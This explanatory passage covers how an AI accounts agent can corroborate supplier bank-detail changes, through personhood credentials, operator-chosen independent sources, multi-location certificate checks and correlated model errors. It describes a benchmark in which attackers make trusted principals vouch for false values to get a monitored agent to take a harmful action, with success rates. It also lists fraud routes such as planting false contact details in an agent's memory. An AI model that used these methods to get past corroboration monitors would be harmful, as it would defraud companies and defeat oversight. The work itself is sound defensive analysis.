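Nobody can backdate an account, but a fraudster can register a hundred accounts today for a few dollars and wait for them to age. Checking an account's age therefore deters mainly fraudsters in a hurry, and they can buy someone else's old account. Domains can also be sold, and they keep their original registration date.

The asking prices for established accounts probably overstate the cost of an account's age, since buyers are also paying for an audience. The YouTube accounts in the 2024 study had a median of 25,700 subscribers, who are of no use to someone confirming a bank account. Asking prices also aren't sale prices. *Chameleon Channels* (2025) found 25,404 listings on the marketplace Fameswap, with a combined asking price of $366.7 million. Only 1,590 transactions had a disclosed amount, totalling $1.16 million, or about $730 each. More sales probably took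 place elsewhere or in private.

A minimum age also shuts out honest newcomers, such as the bookkeeping firm the supplier has just hired. A fraudster who breaks into an old mailbox can meet the minimum without buying an old account.

A record of accurate reports looks like stronger evidence, but the cost of building one depends on what the reports are about. The fraudster can send the agent correct public holidays, office addresses and published price lists for months at almost no cost. A record would be harder to build if the agent counted only facts that an outsider couldn't have known and that someone later confirmed, such as the contents of a delivery. But an honest new source would then also need much longer to establish itself.

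Records in agent registries can be cheap to create when nobody checks what they are based on. On the three blockchains that Xiong and colleagues studied, over 98% of feedback records included neither a declared proof of payment nor a link to a task. They flagged between 59% and 91% of reviewers, depending on the blockchain, as part of apparently coordinated campaigns. Removing these reviewers' feedback left no feedback for 16% of rated agents on Ethereum, 78% on BNB Smart Chain and 87% on Base. One test for coordination was whether reviewers' accounts had received their first funds from the same source. A shared source suggests a common owner but doesn't prove it.

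A registered agent is also a transferable token, so its owner can sell it. The buyer gets the agent's feedback record too, because the feedback refers to the agent's identity. An accounts agent that relied on such a record would need to check when the identity was last transferred.

### Personhood credentials

One person can accumulate all these assets. In *Personhood credentials*, Adler, Hitzig and colleagues (2024) proposed counting people instead. A personhood credential is a digital certificate showing that its holder is a real person who hasn't already received one from the same issuer. The issuer could be a government or another trusted institution, and would rely on something an AI system can't do remotely, such as appearing in person or obtaining a passport. The idea draws on anonymous credentials from the 1980s and on "proof of personhood" systems for blockchains.

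The credential doesn't reveal who its holder is. To use it, the holder gives a service a zero-knowledge proof, which shows cryptographically that a statement is true without disclosing anything else. The service can then confirm that the holder has a valid credential and check whether it has already been used to open an account there. The holder has a different pseudonym at each service, and services and issuers can't link these pseudonyms, even if they cooperate.

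If the accounts agent accepted credentials from only one issuer, the fraudster couldn't appear as five people. But Adler and colleagues favour several issuers, so that none becomes too powerful. One person could then get a credential from each of two issuers and single-handedly open a gate at $k = 2$. If the agent accepts $I$ issuers, $k$ credentials prove only that at least $\lceil k/I \rceil$ people are involved. With three issuers, the agent would need four credentials to be sure that at least two people are involved.

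The privacy protections also help the fraudster attack many companies. A company that catches him can block his credential on its own system, but it can't give other companies a pseudonym they would recognise. He can therefore reuse one credential against 100 companies, as in the last row of the break-even table.

The best-known working scheme is World, formerly Worldcoin, which Sam Altman of OpenAI co-founded. According to Axios' *Sam Altman's "proof of human" company pushes into mainstream services* (2026), about 17.9 million people had signed up by April 2026, roughly 0.2% of the world's population. Users can take a selfie, submit a government ID or have an "orb" scan their iris, and each service chooses which level it requires. The levels offer different protection, and Adler and colleagues warn that AI tools can already fake a selfie with a matching driver's licence.

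World is extending its checks to payments and AI agents. Okta and Vercel are working with the company on tools to verify that a person approved certain actions by AI systems. The Defiant's *World Launches AgentKit to Let AI Agents Carry Proof of Human Backing* (2026) describes a beta product that links an agent to a verified person. Singal's *World brings biometric proof of human to banking and AI agents* (October 2026) reports the launch of tools for banks. Standards are at an earlier stage. Zagarella's *Verified Human Root Attestation for Agent Delegation Chains and Audit Records* (August 2026) proposes a way to record the verified person behind a chain of agents, but it is an individual's draft with no official standing.

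A supplier's bookkeeper is therefore unlikely to have such a credential today, and a gate that required one would reject most honest confirmations.

### People who rent out their credentials

Limiting each person to one credential doesn't stop people from selling it. The Block's *Sam Altman's Worldcoin rolls out fresh measures to combat black market* (2023) reported in May that buyers could get Worldcoin credentials for as little as $30. The company acknowledged the problem and outlined countermeasures. According to Gizmodo, the sellers were in Cambodia, Kenya and a few other countries, and the company said that buyers were getting verified IDs, not iris scans. At $30 each, two credentials would cost the fraudster $60, well within his budget for a large transfer.

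Adler and colleagues anticipate a trade in credentials and suggest making credentials expire or having holders regularly prove themselves again. A blockchain called Idena had already tried a strict version of this. In *Compressed to 0* (2024), Ohlhaver, Nikulin (a founder of Idena) and Berman studied its first three years, 2019 to 2022. Every one to three weeks, all members had to solve six puzzles within the same two minutes, which follows Douceur's advice to test everyone at once. The researchers estimate that even an unusually fast person could maintain only two or three accounts. No bots succeeded in creating accounts during the study.

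Idena also made accounts hard to sell. It locked 20% of each member's earnings in the account, and withdrawing that money cancelled the account's verified status. A seller could withdraw the money right after the sale, so buyers had little reason to trust sellers.

People rented out their accounts instead. Operators paid members to keep passing the tests and to hand over the secret keys that controlled their accounts. The regular tests didn't prevent this because the real person still took them. By May 2022, 23 operators, less than 0.6% of the distinct parties on the network, controlled at least about 40% of the accounts. The rewards were only $2 to $14 per person each time, for about half an hour's work.

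Idena attracted members by paying them, which gave operators a reason to recruit. People might be less willing to hand over a credential that also gave access to their bank or tax records. World may be moving away from the kind of payments that caused trouble at Idena. The Defiant's *World Enters 'Phase 3,' Extends Proof of Human to AI Agents* reports that the company is winding down growth through token rewards and turning to paid verification. But renting credentials for a single fraud may be easier than what Idena's operators did, since the fraudster needs two people once, not hundreds every few weeks.

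An attacker could also recruit two accomplices. Honest people with valid credentials can still repeat the same false report, so more credentials don't mean more evidence roots.

### When the source is a company, a document or an agent

Many sources the accounts agent uses aren't people. A letter in a shared folder can't hold a personhood credential, so the agent would have to find out who wrote it and check that person's credential.

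When a sender claims to represent a company, the agent needs to know whether the sender has authority to speak for it, and a credential that hides the sender's identity doesn't help with that. *How to Count AIs* (2026) describes how a US bank checks a company that asks for credit. The bank looks the company up in the state registry, identifies its managers and contacts them to confirm. This establishes that the company exists and who may act for it, but it doesn't limit how many companies one person can register. If the agent counts each company as a separate source, one person can still pose as many sources by paying more for each identity.

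Agents are the hardest to count. *Toward Web 4.0* (2026) says that proof of personhood depends on a person's body or social ties, whereas anyone can copy an agent's capabilities at almost no cost. It suggests defining an agent's uniqueness through a fingerprint of its model, a statement from its operator or a deposit, but notes that no current standard guarantees agents are distinct. A model fingerprint would work poorly in a corroboration gate, because two unrelated companies may use the same model and one fraudster may use several. If agents carry proof of the person behind them, the gate can count people instead, so a thousand agents with one owner would be one source, although the owner could still rent other people's credentials.

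### Limiting what a false report can earn

If a company can't raise the price of identities enough, it can reduce the gain $G$. *AgentValve* (Zhang, Luo and Kate, 2026) does this for markets in which AI agents buy services from one another. Its system gives each link in a trust graph a monetary capacity, and a payment goes through only if the paths from buyer to seller have enough unused capacity. The system reserves that capacity until the buyer gives feedback. Good or neutral feedback releases it, and bad feedback removes it permanently.

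The total that honest buyers have at risk with dishonest sellers can't exceed the trust that honest agents have extended to those sellers. Sybil identities share this capacity, so a payment to one leaves less for the others. The limit held in tests with up to 10,000 Sybil identities. A new seller must pay a fee for its first link, and approving a common payment costs about $0.04 to $0.21.

The accounts agent could use a simpler limit and send no more than $500 to any new account until the supplier confirms it has arrived. The confirmation would have to come through a contact the company had before the first email, because the fraudster would otherwise confirm the payment himself. With the earlier figures, this limit would reduce his expected gain from one company from $500 to $5, far below his fixed costs, but he could still profit by attacking 11 or more companies. An honest supplier would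 wait a few days longer for the rest of its money.

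## Sources chosen by the operator and held by separate organisations

Easily created identities matter only if the agent counts sources it doesn't know. The company that runs the accounts agent can decide in advance who may confirm an account number. Its list might contain the supplier register, the supplier's bank and the clerk who phones suppliers. The fraudster can still open a thousand email accounts, but the agent won't count them because they aren't on the list. Douceur's proof doesn't rule this out, because the company acts as the authority that certifies which sources are distinct.

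Louck traces TMA-NM's requirement for two trusted principals to separation of duty, an older business rule under which nobody can complete a sensitive transaction alone.

The fraudster now has to get the false number into the named sources. He can compromise a source, for instance by stealing the password of the employee who maintains the register. He can also deceive an honest employee into entering the number, or plant it in data that the source copies. Breaking into a bank's systems is much harder than opening an email account, but deceiving an employee may not be. Forging a letter to the register's staff takes about as much effort as forging an email to the agent. The list still helps because the fraudster has to succeed against particular organisations, each with its own checks, and can't replace one that refuses with one he has invented.

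The agent also has to check that a reply comes from a listed source. An email signed "First Bank, payments team" doesn't prove that the bank sent it. Louck's monitor therefore relies on authenticated channels, such as a connection on which both sides prove their identity.

### When an attacker controls some of the named sources

Louck tested what happens when the attacker already controls trusted principals and makes them vouch for a false value. The test used three models and two versions of the monitor. The naive version counted each principal separately, while the domain-aware version counted all principals in the same *control domain* as one. A control domain is the set of systems that one organisation or administrator can force to give the same answer.

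| Principals the attacker controls | Threshold | Attack success, naive count | Attack success, domain-aware count |
|---|---|---|---|
| One | $k = 2$ | 0% | 0% |
| Two, independent | $k = 2$ | 67% | 67% |
| Two, in one domain | $k = 2$ | 67% | 0% |
| Two, independent | $k = 3$ | 0% | 0% |

The 67% is close to the 68% of laundering attacks that succeeded with no defence. It probably reflects how often the models attempted the harmful action once the gate was open. The first and last rows have zeros because one voucher can't meet a threshold of two and two can't meet a threshold of three.

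The third row is more informative. Suppose the supplier register and the payment-approval service both run on one vendor's platform, and the fraudster has stolen the vendor's administrator password. A naive count gives two confirmations, so the payment goes through, whereas the domain-aware monitor counts only one because the same password controls both sources.

But the monitor had a record of which principals shared a domain, so the test shows that it uses correct domain labels properly, not that it can discover a shared domain. If the operator had listed the vendor's two services under different domains, the domain-aware monitor would also have counted them as two principals.

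Louck defines sources as independent if they have different cryptographic identities, separate administrators and no shared upstream source of data. A program can check the identities, but it usually has to rely on the operator for the other two conditions. Louck names undisclosed shared dependencies as the remaining risk. One suggested remedy is for suppliers of software and data to certify what their services depend on.

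Louck recommends $k = 2$ for routine, reversible actions and $k \geq 3$ for large payments or permission changes. For the most dangerous actions, a user should approve the specific action. Under this policy, a large payment to a new account would need at least three confirmations, because a bank transfer to a fraudster is hard to reverse.

### Checking a website from several places

Website security depends on a large corroboration system with fixed rules about how separate its sources must be. When a browser opens a secure page, it relies on a certificate, a signed file that ties the site's domain name to a cryptographic key. Before a certificate authority issues one, it must confirm that the applicant controls the domain. Often it asks the applicant to put a random code on the website, then fetches the code.

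An attacker can divert that request. Networks use the Border Gateway Protocol (BGP) to tell one another which internet addresses they can reach, and the announcements are unsigned. Someone who runs a network can announce another organisation's addresses, and part of the internet will then send him the traffic meant for them. If the certificate authority is in that part, it fetches the code from his server and issues him a certificate for a site he doesn't own. In tests described in *Securing Internet Applications from Routing Attacks* (2020), this worked against five leading authorities, in as little as 35 seconds. According to *How Effective is Multiple-Vantage-Point Domain Control Validation?* (Cimaszewski, Birge-Lee and colleagues, 2023), the first known thefts came in 2022, when attackers took millions of dollars in cryptocurrency.

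Many of these diversions affect only part of the internet, so an authority that checks from several places has a good chance of reaching the real site from at least one. Princeton CITP, the university's technology policy centre, recounts that Let's Encrypt, the largest authority, announced plans to do this on the day in 2017 when Princeton researchers presented their work on the attack. The CA/Browser Forum, whose members are certificate authorities and browser makers, made the checks compulsory across the industry with *Ballot SC067v3* (2024), which passed with no votes against. Since September 2025, authorities have had to refuse a certificate if too many locations fail to confirm the result.

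The CA/Browser Forum's *Latest Baseline Requirements* now require a certificate authority to repeat its primary check from at least four remote locations, or five from 15 December 2026. Locations count as distinct only if they are at least 500 km apart. Those that confirm the primary check must span at least two of the internet registries' regions. One location may fail to confirm the check if the authority uses five or fewer, and two may if it uses six or more. Locations can't share a cache of address lookups, because an attacker who corrupted it could mislead them all.

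An authority may retry a failed check as often as it likes, but it can't combine confirmations from different attempts. An accounts agent that collects confirmations over several weeks lacks this protection. A fraudster could control the register for an hour in March and deceive someone at the bank in April, and the agent's memory would hold both confirmations. If the agent required fresh answers from all sources at the time of payment, the fraudster would have to control them all at the same time.

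### How well the checks work

In *A Framework to Evaluate MPIC Security using Real-World BGP Announcements*, Birge-Lee, Brown and colleagues (2025) measured the benefit by attacking their own addresses. They made nearly 1,500 false announcements on the real internet and recorded which of 106 cloud locations sent traffic to the attacker as a result. They define a site's resilience as the share of attacking positions from which an attacker would fail to get a certificate. The table gives the median resilience across sites, without accounting for other routing defences.

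| Arrangement | Failures to confirm allowed | Median resilience |
|---|---|---|
| One location | – | at most 53% |
| Let's Encrypt: primary check and four remote locations | 1 | 82% |
| Best choices of a primary check and five remote locations | 1 | at least 92% |
| Best choices of a primary check and six remote locations | 2 | at least 90% |
| Cloudflare: eight locations | 0 | 97% |

Adding a sixth remote location didn't offset the effect of permitting a second failure. In earlier simulations, Cimaszewski and colleagues found that requiring all existing locations to agree would raise Let's Encrypt's median resilience from about 89% to 96.5%. Also adding two locations with other cloud providers would raise it to 99.3%.

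Allowing some failures also changes where the locations should go. If two locations may fail, an attacker can ignore any region that contains only one or two. The strongest sets with six remote locations therefore usually had three in each of two regions, rather than locations spread as widely as possible.

Distance was an imperfect measure of separation. Google's cloud keeps traffic on its own network for as long as it can, so requests from distant cities may leave by similar routes. For a given rule, Google's cloud typically had the lowest resilience of the three cloud providers. Two data centres 500 km apart can still send their requests past the same attacker. Similarly, two departments with different names can have the same administrator.

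Protecting each route also helped. Some networks publish signed records of who may announce their addresses. When Birge-Lee and colleagues accounted for the use of these records as of May 2025, Let's Encrypt's median resilience rose from 82% to 92%. It reached 100% when they assumed that every network used them. Similarly, a company with two trusted sources might gain more from securing the logins to its supplier register than from finding a third source.

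The comparison with the accounts agent is limited because all the locations query the same website. They offer several routes to one source, so someone who has taken over the site will pass every check. Some attackers also hijack traffic by announcing a smaller, more specific block of addresses, which most networks prefer, so every location gets the same false answer. Similarly, a clerk who both emails and phones the supplier is protected against a hijacked mailbox, but not against a dishonest employee at the supplier who handles both.

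### Comparing registries of AI agents

*Multi-Source Corroboration for AI Agent Discovery* (Chandra, 2026) adapts the certificate rule to registries where AI agents look one another up. It is an individual's draft with no formal standing, published on the website of the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which develops internet standards. Signatures on records don't stop a registry from withholding an agent's record, or from giving different callers different records that each have a valid signature. The draft addresses both problems.

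Chandra's procedure queries several registries, possibly from several network locations, and classifies each answer as present, absent or an error. Errors count for neither side, so a brief registry outage isn't treated as evidence that the agent doesn't exist. With fewer than two usable answers, the verdict is "insufficient". Otherwise it is "divergent" if the answers conflict and "agree" if they don't.

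TMA-NM ignores conflicting answers, but Chandra's procedure would report a divergence if two sources confirmed the supplier's new account number while the register still listed the old one. Honest registries take time to update, so the procedure labels a conflict only "suspected" until it finds the conflict again after a set waiting period. The accounts agent could likewise hold the payment to give the register time to record a genuine change.

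Chandra forbids treating two views of one registry as two registries, because a registry that contradicts itself is a different problem from two that disagree. But the threshold for "insufficient" counts answers rather than registries, so one registry queried from two locations gives two answers and can produce the verdict "agree" on its own. The August revision, *Agent Discovery Corroboration* (2026), keeps this rule. However, the signed record lists the source of every answer, so an agent that relies on the verdict can count the registries itself.

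The procedure also cannot detect whether the registries are independent. "Corroboration among k sources is worth exactly the independence among them," Chandra writes, and sources with a common data feed, operator or incentive can repeat the same falsehood. In the draft, Chandra advises operators to choose sources with separate operations and data, and to disclose any dependencies they know of. A person has to supply this information, as with Louck's domain labels.

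### Honest sources that share a mistake

Operators usually find it easier to learn who runs a source than where its data comes from. Suppose the supplier register and an outside credit agency both buy company data from one provider, and the fraudster gets his account number into the provider's records. The agent then receives two confirmations from separate organisations with separate administrators. Nobody at either organisation has lied or lost a password, but both confirmations share the same evidence root.

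The certificate rules include a test that would catch a simpler version of this problem. The CA/Browser Forum requires an authority to consider, before relying on a database, who supplies the data and why, how often the data changes and how hard it is to falsify. The authority's own database doesn't qualify if it exists mainly to satisfy the validation rules. Similarly, a supplier register can't corroborate an email if the accounts department fills it in from suppliers' emails.

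Sources can also make the same mistake without sharing any data. John Knight and Nancy Leveson studied this in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multiversion Programming* (1986). Students at two universities separately wrote 27 programs to the same specification, and the researchers ran them on a million test cases. The programs were mostly very reliable, but several failed on the same case far more often than if their errors had been independent. Some parts of the problem were harder than others, and different programmers went wrong in the same places. Running three versions and taking a majority vote would therefore have added less safety than multiplying their small failure probabilities suggests.

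Language models are especially prone to this problem. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) compared forecasts by GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini models on 568 questions. The models' errors had an average correlation of 0.77, compared with a typical 0.1 to 0.3 for people. By the formula for the effective number of reports, three such models count as about 1.2 independent forecasters, while three people count as 1.9 to 2.5.

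*Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) shows that shared errors can make a majority vote less accurate. When models got a question wrong, they chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. A majority vote of 15 models was right on 84.3% of questions, while the best single model was right on 90.5%. At least one of the 15 had the right answer on 98.4% of questions, but the vote did not always select that answer.

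Choosing models from different companies may not make their errors independent. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) reports that one model from Google and one from the company Writer gave the same answer to more than 99% of the questions that both got wrong, although neither company had disclosed a connection. More accurate models also tended to have more closely correlated errors, so using better models may not solve the problem.

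Correlation between models is a secondary issue for the supplier's email. If a second model reads the email and reports the same account number, this confirms only what the email contains. Even two models with independent errors would agree on the false number, because both would have read the email correctly.

A second model could still help by judging whether the email looks fraudulent. Models are more likely to miss the same problems when a question calls for judgement, so two favourable opinions are weaker evidence than they seem. An unfavourable opinion is still a good reason to phone the supplier. The agent can therefore use a second model to stop a payment without ever counting it as a source that supports one.

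This also affects how operators choose sources. If the register and the credit agency both use language models to extract account numbers from suppliers' letters, and the fraudster sends both the same forged letter, the agent will receive two confirmations that nobody at either organisation has checked.

### The number on file and the number in the email

The clerk can phone the supplier to check the new bank details, but the value of that check depends on where the phone number comes from. If the clerk takes it from the email, the fraudster answers and confirms his own account number. He then controls both the email and the call, even though the call feels like a separate check because it uses a different technology and a human voice. If the clerk instead uses a number from a contract signed two years ago, before the fraud began, the fraudster would have to take over the supplier's phone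 line or deceive whoever answers it.

Certificate authorities have a similar rule when they confirm control of an internet address by phone. They must call the number that the address registry lists for the contact, not one that the applicant provides. The CA/Browser Forum is retiring this method. Authorities should already have stopped using it for new certificates, and must stop by March 2027. They can check the address automatically instead, an option that a clerk verifying a bank account usually doesn't have.

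| Possible second source | What it depends on | Separate from the email? |
|---|---|---|
| A call to a number in the email | Whoever wrote the email | No |
| A reply to the supplier's usual address | The supplier's mailbox | Only if the fraudster doesn't control the mailbox |
| The supplier register, updated from the email | The email | No |
| A second model that reads the email | The email | No |
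| A call to a number from an old contract | The supplier's phone line and staff | Yes |
| The supplier's bank, contacted directly | The bank's own records | Yes |

For an agent with memory, "on file" needs a strict meaning. Suppose the fraudster emails in January that the supplier has a new phone number, and the agent stores it. In March he sends the new bank details. To check them, the clerk asks the agent for the number on file and ends up calling the fraudster. The January email asks for no money, so it may attract no attention.

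The agent therefore has to protect contact details as carefully as account numbers. The clerk's phone number should come from a record that an email can't change, such as the signed contract, or from an entry that someone confirmed using the previous number. The date of an entry in the agent's memory isn't enough reason to trust it, because a patient fraudster can plant false contact details before attempting the fraud.

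Even a good call can fail if the clerk asks the wrong question. An employee who is asked "Did you send us an email about your bank details?" might say yes while thinking of a different message. If the employee instead reads out the account number without hearing it first, the clerk gets a number that didn't come from the email and can compare it with the one that did.

### True claims that nobody on the list can confirm

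A short list of sources leaves many true claims without enough support. In Louck's benchmark, the undefended agent automatically approved every legitimate but uncorroborated action from an untrusted source. TMA-NM automatically approved none of them, which is safer but requires a user to confirm each one.

The operator can reduce that work by naming more sources and accepting confirmation from any two of them, but this also gives the fraudster more pairs of sources to try. In an example with invented figures, each source can confirm 60% of genuine changes of bank, the fraudster has a 5% chance of getting each source to support his number, and all these events are independent.

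| Named sources | Confirmations required | Genuine changes approved automatically | Fraudster gets enough confirmations |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2 | 36% | 0.25% |
| 3 | 2 | 65% | 0.73% |
| 4 | 2 | 82% | 1.4% |
| 4 | 3 | 48% | 0.05% |

Using four sources instead of two more than doubles the share of genuine changes that pass, but makes the fraudster almost six times as likely to succeed. Requiring a third confirmation reverses that increase but sends about half of the genuine changes to the clerk. If there is also a 1% chance that the fraudster corrupts a data feed behind all the sources, every figure in the last column rises above 1%, whatever the threshold.

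Some claims can't have two independent sources. A change of bank has two, the supplier and its bank, but only the supplier knows whether it wants deliveries at a different entrance, and anyone else who confirms that request has learned of it from the supplier. A gate with $k = 2$ must either reject such a claim when it is true or count a copy as a second source. The agent does better to use a contact the company already had to check that the request came from the supplier than to look for a second party to repeat it.

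New suppliers are harder still, because the company has no old contract, no payment history and perhaps no register entry for them. Someone has to find a first trustworthy contact before the agent can check anything. This problem may be rare for a company that buys mostly from long-standing suppliers, but one that deals with new suppliers every week will send much of its work to the clerk, who will then have less time for each confirmation call.
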